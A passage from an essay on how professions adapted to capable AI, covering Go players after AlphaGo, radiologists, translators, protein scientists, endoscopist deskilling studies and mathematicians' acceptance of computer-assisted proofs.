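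In data from Choi and colleagues (2023), players won 2.6 percentage points more often when their opening moves were one point better on average. Over 15 moves, one point per move adds up to about 15 points by the engine's estimate, so only about a sixth of the apparent advantage turned into wins. Part of the shortfall may arise because the calculation does not hold the opponent's moves constant. The rest would make sense if human players make larger mistakes later in the game. A professional who has improved by 0.76 points per move can expect to win about two more games in every hundred against an opponent who has not.

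Younger players' share of wins against older players rose from 53.1 per cent in 2015–16 to 58.5 per cent in 2017–19. After adjusting for rank and for who was playing, the rise was 2.4 percentage points, and better opening moves accounted for only about a fifth of that. Some of the rest could come from improvement later in the game, and some from ordinary ageing, since a 40-year-old in 2015 was 44 by 2019.

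The flat line from 1950 to 2016 could mean either that professionals made almost no progress in the opening, despite constant research, or that they made progress that KataGo's evaluations do not reflect. The programs' dominance makes the first reading more plausible, and that reading would help explain why so many players found it humbling to be overtaken.

### New moves and less variety

Shin and colleagues measured novelty as well as quality. They compared the sequence of moves in each game with all earlier games in the database and found the first move that made the sequence new. They then calculated:

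novelty index = 60 − number of the first new move

A game that first departs from all earlier games at move 9 scores 51, and one that does so at move 15 scores 45. The index tends to fall over time because each year adds more games to the record, which makes novelty harder. After superhuman programs appeared, it jumped. The jump remained when the researchers added 600,000 moves from an AI's games against itself to the record, dated as if they came before 2016. Players were therefore not just repeating the main lines of those games, though a sample of that size cannot include everything a professional might have seen on their own computer.

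Novel moves also became much better. The table shows the quality of novel and non-novel moves, in percentage points relative to non-novel moves before AI, calculated from the coefficients in Shin and colleagues (2023).

| | Before AI | After AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other moves | 0 | +0.60 | +0.60 |
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 | +1.11 |

Before AI, novel moves lost 0.61 points more than other moves, but afterwards the difference fell to 0.09 points. Players could now check an idea with a program before trying it in a tournament, which may be why their experiments went wrong less often.

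The paper's title attributes better decisions to increased novelty, but the paper's figures don't establish that novelty caused the improvement. Only one of a game's first 60 moves can be its first departure from precedent. Even with an improvement of 1.11 points, these moves directly account for only about 3 per cent of the total gain. A new move could also improve later moves by leading to positions that suit the player, but the paper leaves that causal question to future research.

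Other evidence suggests that players have replaced a wide range of old openings with a small number of new ones. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, studied corner openings in professional games from 2003 to 2021. They defined a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in the first corner where the players fight. For each year they calculated the combined share of the four most popular patterns, and a standard index of concentration:

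concentration = Σ (share of each pattern)²

The four most popular patterns accounted for 8 to 13 per cent of play in the years before 2017 and as much as 37 per cent afterwards. The concentration index rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, which is equivalent to going from about 200 equally popular patterns to 20.

A single pattern accounted for much of this. Professionals had almost never played it before 2017, but its share soon reached 18.7 per cent. The square of that share is 0.035, which would be about 70 per cent of the index at its new level.

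The paper reports that the ten leading patterns of 2021 made up 66.8 per cent of play among the top tenth of professionals that year, while the same ten made up 4 per cent in 2003. Players in 2003 had other favourites, so the increase reflects both a change in which patterns players favoured and a loss of variety. The rise in the share of each year's four most popular patterns is a better measure of lost variety.

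Play can become both newer and more uniform. If a hundred professionals abandon fifty traditional openings for the same three modern ones, their games will differ from past games and resemble each other. The novelty index compares games with earlier ones, whereas the concentration index compares games from the same year.

The loss of variety also has limits. The 2025 study covers only eight moves in one corner, while a professional game often lasts more than 200. Choi and colleagues (2025) found that players now spend less time on these standard patterns and more on the later stages, where preparation is of little use. Critics who call this loss the end of creativity in Go are right about the first corner, but nobody has produced comparable figures for the rest of the game.

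Lee Sedol thinks individual styles are already returning. According to Jang, he said in September 2026 that after years of study players understand AI much better and have begun to play a distinctly human Go again. The systematic data end in 2021, too early to test this. Repeating the corner study with games from 2022 to 2026 would be a good start.

### The gap between the best players and the rest

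In a July lecture reported in Seoul Shinmun's *‘알파고 대국’ 10주년 맞은 이세돌* (2026), Lee also said that the spread of AI had widened the skill gap between professionals because the leading players use it better. In September he added that someone who understood even three out of ten AI moves could be among the top players.

According to the best measurements, the gap between stronger and weaker professionals narrowed, at least in openings. Choi and colleagues (2023) found that the top tenth of professionals reduced the losses from their moves by up to 44.8 per cent, while the bottom fifth reduced theirs by up to 49.3 per cent. The weaker players also started with larger losses, so their absolute improvement was greater.

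The 2025 study partly supports Lee. The ten leading patterns of 2021 made up 66.8 per cent of play among the top tenth of players but 52.6 per cent among the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues argue that the best players are better able to work out why a program's suggestion is good and what to do next. That is plausible, but the figures show only that strong players adopted the new patterns more widely. They don't show that weaker players understood the patterns less, or that adopting them widened the gap in results.

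Both accounts could be true of different parts of the game. Weaker professionals can copy good openings, and everyone's room for improvement there is limited because no one can do better than play without mistakes. Once most players open well, results depend more on the middle game, where a deeper understanding of AI's ideas might give the best players an advantage that would not show up in scores for opening moves.

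The dates also differ, since the study that found a narrowing ends in 2019, less than three years after the first strong programs became public, and Lee was talking about 2026. Leading players may have needed longer to get more out of the same software than other players did. But Lee's most vivid example, the distance between himself and Shin Jinseo, is poor evidence for the profession as a whole, because he retired in 2019 and was already above the median age that separated the players who gained most from those who gained least.

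Researchers could test Lee's claim directly, without an engine. They could take everyone on the professional rating list in early 2016 and track how often the top tenth beat the others each year up to 2026, adjusting for age and new entrants. If Lee is right, the top tenth's win rate should have risen.

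## Radiologists, translators and protein scientists: what happened after the forecasts

Go professionals kept their tournaments after AlphaGo because sponsors and viewers pay to watch people play. A hospital pays for a correct diagnosis, a client for a usable translation and a drug company for an accurate protein structure, and they have little reason to care whether a person produced it. Radiologists, translators and protein scientists therefore seemed to have more to fear from capable machines than Go players. So far radiologists have prospered, translators have lost work, and leading protein scientists have moved to new problems.

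### The forecast about radiologists

In the bluntest of these forecasts, Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his research on neural networks, said at a 2016 conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the job better within five years, or ten at most, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) recounts in Fortune. The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, recalls that the other researchers on stage did not object and that he himself found the argument compelling.

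Early results seemed to support Hinton. Mousa writes in *AI isn't replacing radiologists* that CheXNet, a model released in 2017 and trained on more than 100,000 chest X-rays, could detect pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. A physician writing in The New Republic, who was at college when Hinton spoke, remembers the late 2010s as full of articles announcing the end of radiology.

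Medical students took the warnings seriously. Gong and colleagues surveyed 322 Canadian students for a 2019 paper, and about two-thirds expected AI to reduce demand for radiologists, though fewer than a third expected it to replace them. About one in six of the students who would otherwise have made radiology their first choice had ruled it out because of AI. In a British survey by Sit and colleagues (2020), about half of 484 students said AI made them less likely to consider the specialty. But these students had chosen to answer a questionnaire about AI, and many were years away from picking a specialty.

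Hospitals kept hiring radiologists. In 2025 American training programmes offered a record 1,208 radiology posts, 4 per cent more than the year before, and vacancy rates reached an all-time high, according to Mousa. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota had 400 radiologists, 55 per cent more than in 2016 (Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*). Official projections show radiology jobs growing by 5 per cent from 2024 to 2034, compared with 3 per cent for all occupations, according to CNN's *This job has become the ultimate case study*.

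Pay rose too, though by much less after inflation. Mousa gives an average income of 520,000 dollars in 2025, over 48 per cent more than in 2015. American consumer prices rose by about 36 per cent in that decade, so the real gain was about 9 per cent. Quiroz-Gutierrez gives an average of 571,000 dollars for the same year, so the difference is probably due to different surveys, not a recent rise.

Following Hinton's advice would have worsened the shortage of radiologists because training takes so long. An American who started medical school in 2016 would have finished training as a radiologist around 2025, when hospitals were struggling to fill vacancies.

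### Reading scans and the rest of the job

Gans separates Hinton's prediction, that software would read images without human help, from his advice to stop training radiologists. The advice also depended on what else radiologists do, how many scans doctors order and who is liable for mistakes. Hinton had no special knowledge of these. In 2025 he conceded that he had focused too narrowly on image analysis, according to The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*. He still thought he had the direction right, with AI making radiologists more efficient instead of replacing them.

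Reading images may be a minority of the work. Mousa cites a 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals, who spent 36 per cent of their time on it. They spent the rest supervising examinations, discussing results with other doctors, teaching, and checking which scans to do and how. A simple formula gives the effect of faster reading on the number of radiologists that hospitals need:

radiologists needed = D × (1 − r × s)

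Here D is the number of scans relative to before, r is the share of time that radiologists spend reading, and s is the share of that reading time that software saves. Solving for the D that keeps the number of radiologists constant gives these results:

| Share of time spent reading | Reading time saved | Growth in scans that keeps staffing constant |
|---|---|---|
| 36% | Half | 22% |
| 36% | All | 56% |
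| 90% | Half | 82% |
| 90% | All | 900% |

Demand for scans has grown that fast before. In the early 2000s, hospitals replaced film with digital images. At Vancouver General Hospital, radiologists' productivity rose by 27 per cent for plain X-rays and 98 per cent for CT scans within a year. Between 2000 and 2008, imaging per insured American rose by 60 per cent, and Mousa reports that no radiologists lost their jobs. Results came back sooner, so doctors ordered scans they would once have skipped. Scanners also improved in those years, so the switch to digital images doesn't explain all of the growth.

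The bottom half of the table is less comforting. A reader of Mousa's article objected that many radiologists now work remotely and do little except read scans. For them, software that read every scan would be a disaster unless the number of scans rose tenfold.

Software has saved much less time than one would expect from its test scores. Most of the products Mousa describes look for one finding in one type of image, and strokes, breast cancer and lung cancer account for about 60 per cent of them. Accuracy can fall by up to 20 percentage points on scans from another hospital. One radiologist told her of a model that labels surgical staples as bleeding.

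There had already been one such disappointment in mammography. The US regulator approved software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms in 1998, and the public insurer Medicare later paid radiologists 7 dollars extra for each mammogram they read with it. By 2010 radiologists were using the software on about 74 per cent of American mammograms. But in a study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics, the seven clinics that adopted it did 20 per cent more biopsies and did not find more cancer. Medicare stopped the extra payment in 2018.

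Law and insurance also protect radiologists. Software that assists a doctor only has to match products already on the market, but software that works alone must also detect scans it can't handle and leave them unread. Malpractice policies often cover only readings that a licensed physician has reviewed, and one insurer offers an "Absolute AI Exclusion". Insurers reason that a software fault could harm thousands of patients before anyone noticed.

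### What newer systems might change

Radiology AI is moving beyond models that each handle a single finding. Wu (2026), in *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI*, writes that some systems now generate preliminary interpretations or suggest diagnoses. WKNO's *How AI is reshaping radiology* (2026) reports that new practices organised around AI claim to make radiologists more efficient and, in some cases, to diagnose patients better. These practices are selling a service, so independent measurements would be more convincing.

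Radiologists could lose income without losing their jobs. In a podcast, the radiologist Wendie Berg suggested that autonomous AI might cause "dramatic shifts in compensation" for breast specialists, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Could Autonomous AI Lead to 'Dramatic Shifts in Compensation' for Breast Radiologists?* (2026). Many of these specialists are now paid mainly by the relative value unit, a score that American insurers assign to each service.

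Suppose, for example, that a radiologist reads 100 mammograms and earns the same fee for each. Sixty are easy and take one minute each, and the other 40 take four minutes each, so the radiologist earns 100 fees for 220 minutes of work. If AI reads the easy ones without a radiologist, the radiologist earns 40 fees for 160 minutes, which is 45 per cent less per minute, and every remaining case is difficult. A higher fee for difficult cases could make up for this, so the outcome depends on what insurers decide to pay.

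Issue Number One (2026), a publication of the City University of New York's journalism school, reports that radiologists worry more about AI changing their work than about being replaced. The more immediate concern is a heavier workload, because hospitals may expect them to review more images in less time. The American market had 25 AI radiology products in 2016, and the regulator approved 253 more in the latest year.

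The strong figures for radiologists' posts and pay are mostly from 2025. They show that a decade of narrow tools did not reduce demand, but they came too early to measure the effect of systems that can draft a whole report.

### Translators' lost work

Translators faced useful machines earlier. Google released its Translate app in 2010, and in 2016 it switched to neural networks, which produce much more fluent text. Understanding AI's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI* reports that by 2023 translators had dealt with competition from AI daily for over five years. Marc Eybert-Guillon, who runs a company that translates video games, compared his profession to the "First time?" meme, in which a man with a noose around his neck puts that question to a newly condemned man.

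More than 75 per cent of translators in a 2024 survey feared that generative AI would hurt their incomes, according to a summary by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes for Convoco. In a survey that year by the Society of Authors, a British union, 36 per cent of translators said they had already lost work to generative AI and 43 per cent said it had reduced their income. Members who had lost work may have been more likely to respond, and many of the union's translators work on books, which are a small part of the trade.

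Comparing places gives better evidence. In *Lost in translation*, Frey and Llanos-Paredes (2025) used local interest in Google Translate to measure its uptake across 695 local labour markets in the United States, and compared this with the growth of translator employment after 2010.

Areas where people use Google Translate heavily may also differ in other ways that affect translators' jobs. A city with many new immigrants, for example, needs both the app and human translators, which would hide any harm the app did. Frey and Llanos-Paredes therefore also used an instrumental variable, a factor that affects how much people use the app but should not otherwise affect translators' jobs. They still found a negative relationship.

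They estimate that each extra percentage point of growth in machine translation use slowed the growth of translator employment by about 0.7 percentage points. As a result, roughly 28,000 jobs were never created between 2010 and 2023. That is a large effect, since the United States had fewer than 80,000 translators and interpreters in 2023, but few employers would have announced dismissals. They also found that better machine translation reduced employers' demand for foreign-language skills in general.

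The main weakness of the comparison is that translators can easily work for distant clients. A translator in Tucson can lose a client in Boston, so the lost work need not be where people use the app most, and comparing local areas may understate the total loss. US statistics also put translators and interpreters in the same occupation, so growth in spoken interpreting can hide losses in written translation.

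*Does AI Replace Labor (yet)?*, a study of a large freelancing website, avoids the first problem by comparing languages instead of places. Google introduced its neural translation system for some languages and not others, so access was close to staggered. The study found a considerable drop in translation jobs on the website for the languages the system covered. The drop was larger for standardised jobs than for creative ones, which fits what translators say about where people are still needed. A freelancing website probably attracts clients who care about price, so agencies with demanding customers may have seen a smaller drop.

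More recent figures are worse. Translators' share of American employment has fallen almost 20 per cent from its peak, and their typical wages are now consistently below those of the whole workforce, according to the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*. These national figures don't isolate the effect of AI from other causes, but they are consistent with the two comparisons.

Frey and Llanos-Paredes describe the American translation industry's sales as growing from 33.5 billion dollars in 2012 to 37 billion in 2021. Inflation was about 18 per cent over those years, so sales shrank by roughly 6 per cent in real terms. The amount of translated text may still have soared, because machines made each page much cheaper. Cheaper scans brought radiologists more work because each scan still needed a radiologist, but many clients are happy with a translation that no translator has seen.

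### Correcting the machine's output

Much of the remaining work is post-editing. The client or agency machine-translates a text, and the translator corrects the result against the original. Agencies usually pay less per word for this than for a new translation, on the grounds that the machine has done most of the work.

A translator's hourly income depends on speed as well as the rate:

hourly income = rate per word × words per hour

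Suppose a translator earns 10 cents a word and translates 500 words an hour, making 50 dollars an hour. If post-editing a machine draft pays 6 cents a word, the translator must work 67 per cent faster, at 833 words an hour, to earn the same. That may be easy with a clean draft of an instruction manual, but with a bad draft of a contract, the translator still has to read both the original and the draft closely and may have to rewrite whole paragraphs at the lower rate. The agency often sets the discount before anyone knows how good the draft is.

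Even a translator who reaches that speed now needs 67 per cent more text to fill the same working week. If clients don't supply it, there are fewer paid hours for translators, at the same hourly income. Reliable figures on hourly earnings from post-editing are scarce, partly because many translators are freelancers. It is therefore unclear how much of the fall in wages comes from lower rates and how much from fewer hours or the loss of better-paid jobs.

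Post-editing also changes the translator's job from writing the first version to checking the machine's. In the first human–engine chess teams, by contrast, the player chose the plan and used the engine to check it. Checking leaves translators less room for the choices of tone and phrasing that attract many people to the work. In Petriglieri's terms, this threatens the enactment of the translator's identity as well as its value.

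### Protein scientists and AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Finding the shape in a laboratory can take months or years, so scientists have long tried to calculate it from the order of the amino acids. Every two years they test their methods in CASP, a blind assessment in which teams receive the sequences of proteins whose structures laboratories have worked out but not yet published.

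DeepMind first entered CASP in 2018. Its program AlphaFold won, with a comfortable lead over the second-placed group at predicting new kinds of fold. The best-known account of the reaction is *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (AlQuraishi, 2018), by a computational biologist who had competed himself. It describes existential angst among the academics at the meeting.

AlQuraishi did not blame DeepMind. He called the result a ["serious indictment of academic science"](#)

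Dozens of university groups had worked on predicting protein structures, with perhaps a few hundred researchers between them (AlQuraishi). AlQuraishi was harsher about drug companies than about academics, because the companies had far more to gain from the answer than DeepMind's owner did. He described their basic research groups as "laughable" for letting a complete outsider beat them. But AlphaFold learned from structures that academic laboratories had published over decades, and it built on academic methods for comparing related proteins. Academics had been slower to combine these data and methods.

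The second version of AlphaFold, in 2020, was far better. CASP scores a prediction by laying it over the laboratory structure and counting how many amino acids are close to their correct positions:

score = (P₁ + P₂ + P₄ + P₈) / 4

Here P₁ is the percentage of amino acids within 1 ångström (a ten-billionth of a metre) of the right place, P₂ the percentage within 2 ångströms, and so on. A prediction with 75, 92, 98 and 100 per cent within the four distances scores about 91. AlphaFold scored above 90 on about two-thirds of the proteins, according to *DeepMind and CASP14*, from the International Union of Crystallography. Above 90, the differences between predicted and measured positions are about as large as the errors in laboratory work.

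The mood in 2020 combined admiration with a sense of loss. Protein researchers at Oxford wrote on their blog, Blopig, that AlphaFold2 was astoundingly good, but warned that its details were still unknown. AlQuraishi subtitled his second post, *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14*, "It feels like one's child has left home." He also wrote that his first post had made him a spokesperson for a field too large and diverse for him to represent, so his feelings are weak evidence of how a typical protein scientist felt.

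Afterwards many of these scientists worked with AlphaFold or moved to other problems. David Baker's group in Seattle published its own program, RoseTTAFold, in 2021, and AlQuraishi helped lead OpenFold, a version of AlphaFold that anyone could retrain. Laboratory scientists used predicted structures to interpret their own measurements. At the next CASP, in 2022, many of the best teams built on AlphaFold to predict how several proteins fit together, a problem the 2020 results had left open.

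Baker's group also designed proteins that do not exist in nature. In 2024 he received half of the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for protein design, and Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the other half. But machines can soon solve new problems too. AlphaFold 3, also from 2024, predicts how proteins bind to each other, to DNA and to small molecules such as drugs.

Protein scientists had an advantage over translators because a protein structure is usually a step towards something else, such as a drug or an explanation of a disease. Solving structures therefore made other problems easier to work on. But the successes all come from prominent groups. A small team that had spent ten years improving an older prediction method might have lost its grants without anyone writing about it.

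### Endoscopists working without AI

Professionals who keep their jobs and work with AI may still lose skill. The best-known evidence concerns endoscopists, doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. During a colonoscopy, they look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

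*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. After that, they worked with or without AI depending on the date. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex.

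Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who expect help from AI become less motivated and less focused without it. If they are right, trials may also have exaggerated the benefits of AI. In the later period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of colonoscopies with AI and 22.4 per cent without, but both rates were below the original 28.4 per cent.

The 25.3 per cent figure is also a reason for doubt. An earlier trial found that this system raised detection by about 20 per cent in relative terms, yet here doctors with AI found no more than they had without it a few months before. Detection would have fallen both with and without AI if patients in the later period had fewer adenomas or doctors were rushing. The study can't rule this out because it had no comparison group of endoscopists who never received AI.

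Doctors were busier. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the spare capacity to see patients from their waiting lists. Colonoscopies rose by 74 per cent, from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, said that fatigue or lack of time might explain the result. He also questioned whether doctors with an average of more than 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might only have changed their habits.

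Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, points out that the study did not record how long doctors spent examining the bowel, which would have helped test whether they were rushing. The result also depends heavily on one centre, where detection fell from 39.7 to 27.6 per cent. Without that centre, the overall drop is 4.5 points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 9.5 points to a rise of 0.6. Excluding the worst centre after seeing the results is unfair to the study, but it shows that the finding is fragile. An unusually high rate at one centre would also tend to fall back anyway.

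In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) report a Norwegian trial that followed 13 endoscopists before, during and after their use of AI. They counted colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres, so their rates are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
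|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced Norwegians' rate hardly changed. AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it, but their results afterwards were no better than before when adjusted for differences between patients. A moderate loss of skill remains possible, because the confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall from 28.3 to about 23 per cent.

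The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were switching between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill might disappear once doctors stop using AI, which would fit Osmani's idea of changed habits.

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) covers three years at a Japanese hospital where half of the examination rooms had AI. Adenoma detection without AI did not decline. But doctors may have improved with practice during that time, which could have hidden a loss from relying on AI. Doctors also found invasive cancer in 1.8 per cent of the patients they examined without AI and 0.7 per cent of those they examined with it. *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), by Okumura's team, attributes this gap mainly to unmeasured differences between the two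 groups of patients, which could also have affected the adenoma detection rates.

Some doctors would not regard every loss of unaided skill as harmful. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argued that endoscopists with AI might focus less on spotting polyps and more on examining the whole bowel and deciding how to manage what they find. They consider this safe only if doctors can still cope when the AI fails, and they recommend regular practice with it switched off. The advice is sensible, but Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, told Scientific American that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

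Go players choose their own moves during a game and consult the AI afterwards, so they get feedback on their own judgement. An endoscopist using AI, by contrast, may see the box it draws around a polyp before noticing the polyp. A trial could test whether this order matters by having one group of endoscopists finish their own search before the AI shows its marks and another group search with the marks visible, then measuring how well each group finds polyps without AI.

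## How mathematicians took in computers before 2026

Mathematicians had half a century to get used to computers before machines began to overtake them. The first shock came in 1976, when Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois used a computer to prove the four-color conjecture.

### The four-colour theorem

The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that no two regions sharing a border have the same colour. The problem dates from 1852. Alfred Kempe and Peter Guthrie Tait published proofs in 1879 and 1880, and each stood for 11 years before anyone noticed it was wrong, according to *Some instructive mathematical errors* (2021).

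Appel and Haken used Kempe's strategy on a much larger scale. If some maps needed a fifth colour, one of them would have the fewest regions. Appel and Haken listed small clusters of regions and showed that this smallest map would have to contain at least one of them. They then showed that it could not contain any of them, so no map needs a fifth colour.

The computer was essential for the second step. A ring of regions surrounds each cluster. Four colours suffice for the map without the cluster, because that map is smaller, so the ring already has some colouring. In the simplest cases, the computer checked that every possible colouring of the ring either extends to the cluster or can be turned into one that does by swapping two colours in part of the map. The number of ways to colour a ring of n regions is:

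colourings = 3ⁿ + 3 × (−1)ⁿ

The largest rings had 14 regions, which can be coloured in 4,782,972 ways, or 199,291 if colourings that differ only in the names of the colours count as one. Appel and Haken had 1,834 clusters to check, though a later version used 1,482. Aberdein's *The Uses of Argument in Mathematics* gives the later figure. The computer took about 1,200 hours.

Many mathematicians disliked the result, partly because nobody could check it by reading. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) quotes Appel and Haken's description of the proof as 50 pages of text and diagrams, 85 pages with almost 2,500 more diagrams, and 400 pages on microfiche. It also quotes the mathematician Oscar Lanford, who held that anyone using a computer in a proof must show that the program is correct and understand how the machine rounds numbers and how its operating system works. Rounding doesn't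 matter when counting colourings, but few mathematicians in 1976 could meet his other requirements.

Philosophers debated whether the proof gave people mathematical knowledge or only empirical knowledge, like the result of an experiment. In 1980 Detlefsen and Luker argued that it was empirical, but that this was nothing new because mathematics had in some sense always been empirical. According to *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024), Tyler Burge later rejected that view and held that the computer's output gave people more than empirical grounds for believing the theorem.

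Paul Halmos complained instead that humanity had learned "mighty little" from the proof, an objection that even a perfect check of the program would not have resolved. *Coloring graphs using topology* (2014) quotes his remark along with other reactions.

Mathematicians gradually accepted Appel and Haken's computer-assisted proof of the four color theorem. In a 1989 book, the two corrected some minor errors in it. Paul Erdős said in 1991 that he would prefer a proof without a computer but would accept this one, since "beggars cannot be choosers". Four other mathematicians published a simpler proof in 1997, though it still needed a computer.

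Georges Gonthier of Microsoft Research then produced a formal proof, which he finished in 2004 and announced in 2005. It runs to about 60,000 lines in Coq, a proof assistant (a program that checks whether each step follows from the axioms). Buzzard (2021), in *What is the point of computers?*, explains how it differs from Appel and Haken's computer proof. Gonthier's proof also covers the reasoning that Appel and Haken did by hand. Readers have to trust only Coq, which has a small core and many users, whereas few people had ever read Appel and Haken's program.

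The formal proof largely resolved the worry about bugs, but not Halmos's complaint. By then, many of the original objectors had retired. In 2010 E. B. Davies wrote that some mathematicians had found computer proofs upsetting but that the next generation had learned to accept them, so better checking may not be the only reason for their acceptance.

### Thurston and the field of foliations

William Thurston, who won a Fields Medal (one of the highest honours in mathematics) for his work in geometry, argued in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994) that the controversy arose because people wanted to understand why the theorem was true, as well as to know that it was. He thought it had little to do with bugs. In his view, the purpose of mathematics is to help people understand and think about it, and proving theorems is only part of that. He compared the case to a newcomer to computing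 who prints the first 10,000 primes and then realises they didn't want a list of answers.

Thurston's best-known example came from his own career. In the early 1970s he worked on foliations, ways of filling a space with thin layers, like the pages of a book. Laudenbach and Papadopoulos (2019) write in *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* that he solved all the major open problems in four or five years. Mathematicians began advising each other to avoid the subject, graduate students stopped studying it, and a leading research group at Orsay, near Paris, eventually disappeared.

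Thurston said the field still had interesting questions. He blamed its decline partly on his papers, which assumed background knowledge that newcomers lacked. He also blamed a system that rewards people for proving theorems, because he had left few for others to prove. He tried to avoid both problems in his next subject, three-dimensional spaces, which flourished. He sent notes explaining his way of thinking to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people, and he held back some theorems so that others could get credit for them.

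Two fields and one mathematician are weak evidence for a general rule. The Poincaré conjecture, then one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, would have attracted people to the study of three-dimensional spaces anyway. Laudenbach and Papadopoulos confirm that foliations declined, but they rely on Thurston's own essay to explain why.

Thurston gave two reasons why people left the field. Clearer explanations would have kept those who couldn't follow his proofs, but would have done little to keep those who left because he had taken the best theorems. Machine proofs could also create the first problem, since Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* reports that Terence Tao warned in 2026 about theorems that no human can explain.

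Thurston was also defending himself against the mathematicians Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, who had criticised him for announcing results without publishing full proofs. They answered in *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"* that a mathematician of his extraordinary power should be careful about generalising from his own experience. Hanna and Larvor, in *As Thurston Says?*, warn against treating Thurston's reply as a neutral description of the profession.

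### Ellenberg's argument and Gowers's forecast

The mathematician Jordan Ellenberg was more relaxed about computers. In a passage from his 2014 book *How Not to Be Wrong*, quoted by Understanding AI, he wrote that many calculations used to count as research, but mathematicians stopped regarding them as mathematics once a laptop could do them. He expected mathematicians to redefine their work in the same way if machines took over more of today's research: "We'll reclassify that research as 'computation.'"

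In the early twentieth century, before electronic computers, G. H. Hardy and Srinivasa Ramanujan relied on tables that Percy MacMahon had calculated by hand (Freiberger and Thomas, *The future of proof*, 2015). According to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematical Beauty, Truth and Proof in the Age of AI* (2025), optimisation, the search for the best solution to a problem, was once more central to pure mathematics. After computers turned much of it into calculation, it came to belong mainly to applied mathematics.

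But these precedents come from the people who adapted. Many others earned a living as human calculators until machines eliminated their jobs. Mathematicians can say computers never put them out of work partly because they don't count the human calculators as mathematicians.

Ellenberg's argument also depends on there always being harder work that people can do better than machines. He allowed for one exception, in which machines completely surpass human mental powers and end civilisation. But machines could surpass mathematicians at mathematics without ending civilisation, and his argument offers no reassurance about that case.

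Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial intelligence and inherent mathematical difficulty*, argue from the theory of computation that discovering proofs is inherently hard. No algorithm can settle every mathematical question, so machines will never run out of open problems. But Freiberger and Thomas point out that Kurt Gödel's related limits on what axioms can prove restrict human mathematicians just as much. People may therefore have no advantage in solving the problems that remain. Moving to harder work also takes time, and a mathematician who needs five years to master a new field gains little if machines master it in two.

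Timothy Gowers, another Fields medallist, had already questioned in 2000 whether people would keep their lead over computers. In an essay with a section called "Will Mathematics Exist in 2099?", he predicted that within a century computers would be so good at proving theorems that pure research would be "completely revolutionized". He also imagined a conversation between a mathematician and a computer two or three decades later. The mathematician asks whether every sufficiently large set of a certain kind contains three evenly spaced numbers. The computer answers yes, because the same number can be chosen three times. After the mathematician corrects it, the computer suggests a method that doesn't help, then gives a useful example.

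Gowers wrote an imagined conversation between a mathematician and a computer to show that a computer could be very helpful without being especially clever. Kontorovich (2025), in *The Shape of Math To Come*, found the conversation "eerily similar" to working with a chatbot. Gowers had hoped for a golden age in which computers assisted people but left the deep ideas to them. *Doubly Saturated Ramsey Graphs* (2026) declares that this golden age has begun.

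Gowers and Ellenberg could agree about that stage, but at a panel in 2015 Gowers said there was a good chance that computers would replace human mathematicians by the end of the century. He argued that once computers could prove results well enough, they would also learn which results were worth proving.

Some people found such forecasts offensive. In *The Politics of Timothy Gowers. 2* (2012), an anonymous mathematician accused Gowers of advocating the elimination of mathematics as a significant human activity. Doron Zeilberger welcomed the prospect. In *WZ Theory, Chapter II* (1998), a year after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, he predicted that computers would do all the serious mathematics and that people would keep doing mathematics as a competitive sport with rich celebrities.

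### Proof assistants

Most mathematicians ignored proof assistants for decades. The first appeared in the 1960s, but in 1994 Thurston considered formal proofs "mostly irrelevant" for the time being. He did expect the programs to become standard tools eventually. Hanna and Larvor cite Alan Bundy's 2011 list of mathematicians' reasons for not using automated provers: the provers were hard to use and too weak to prove new conjectures, and mathematicians enjoyed proving things themselves.

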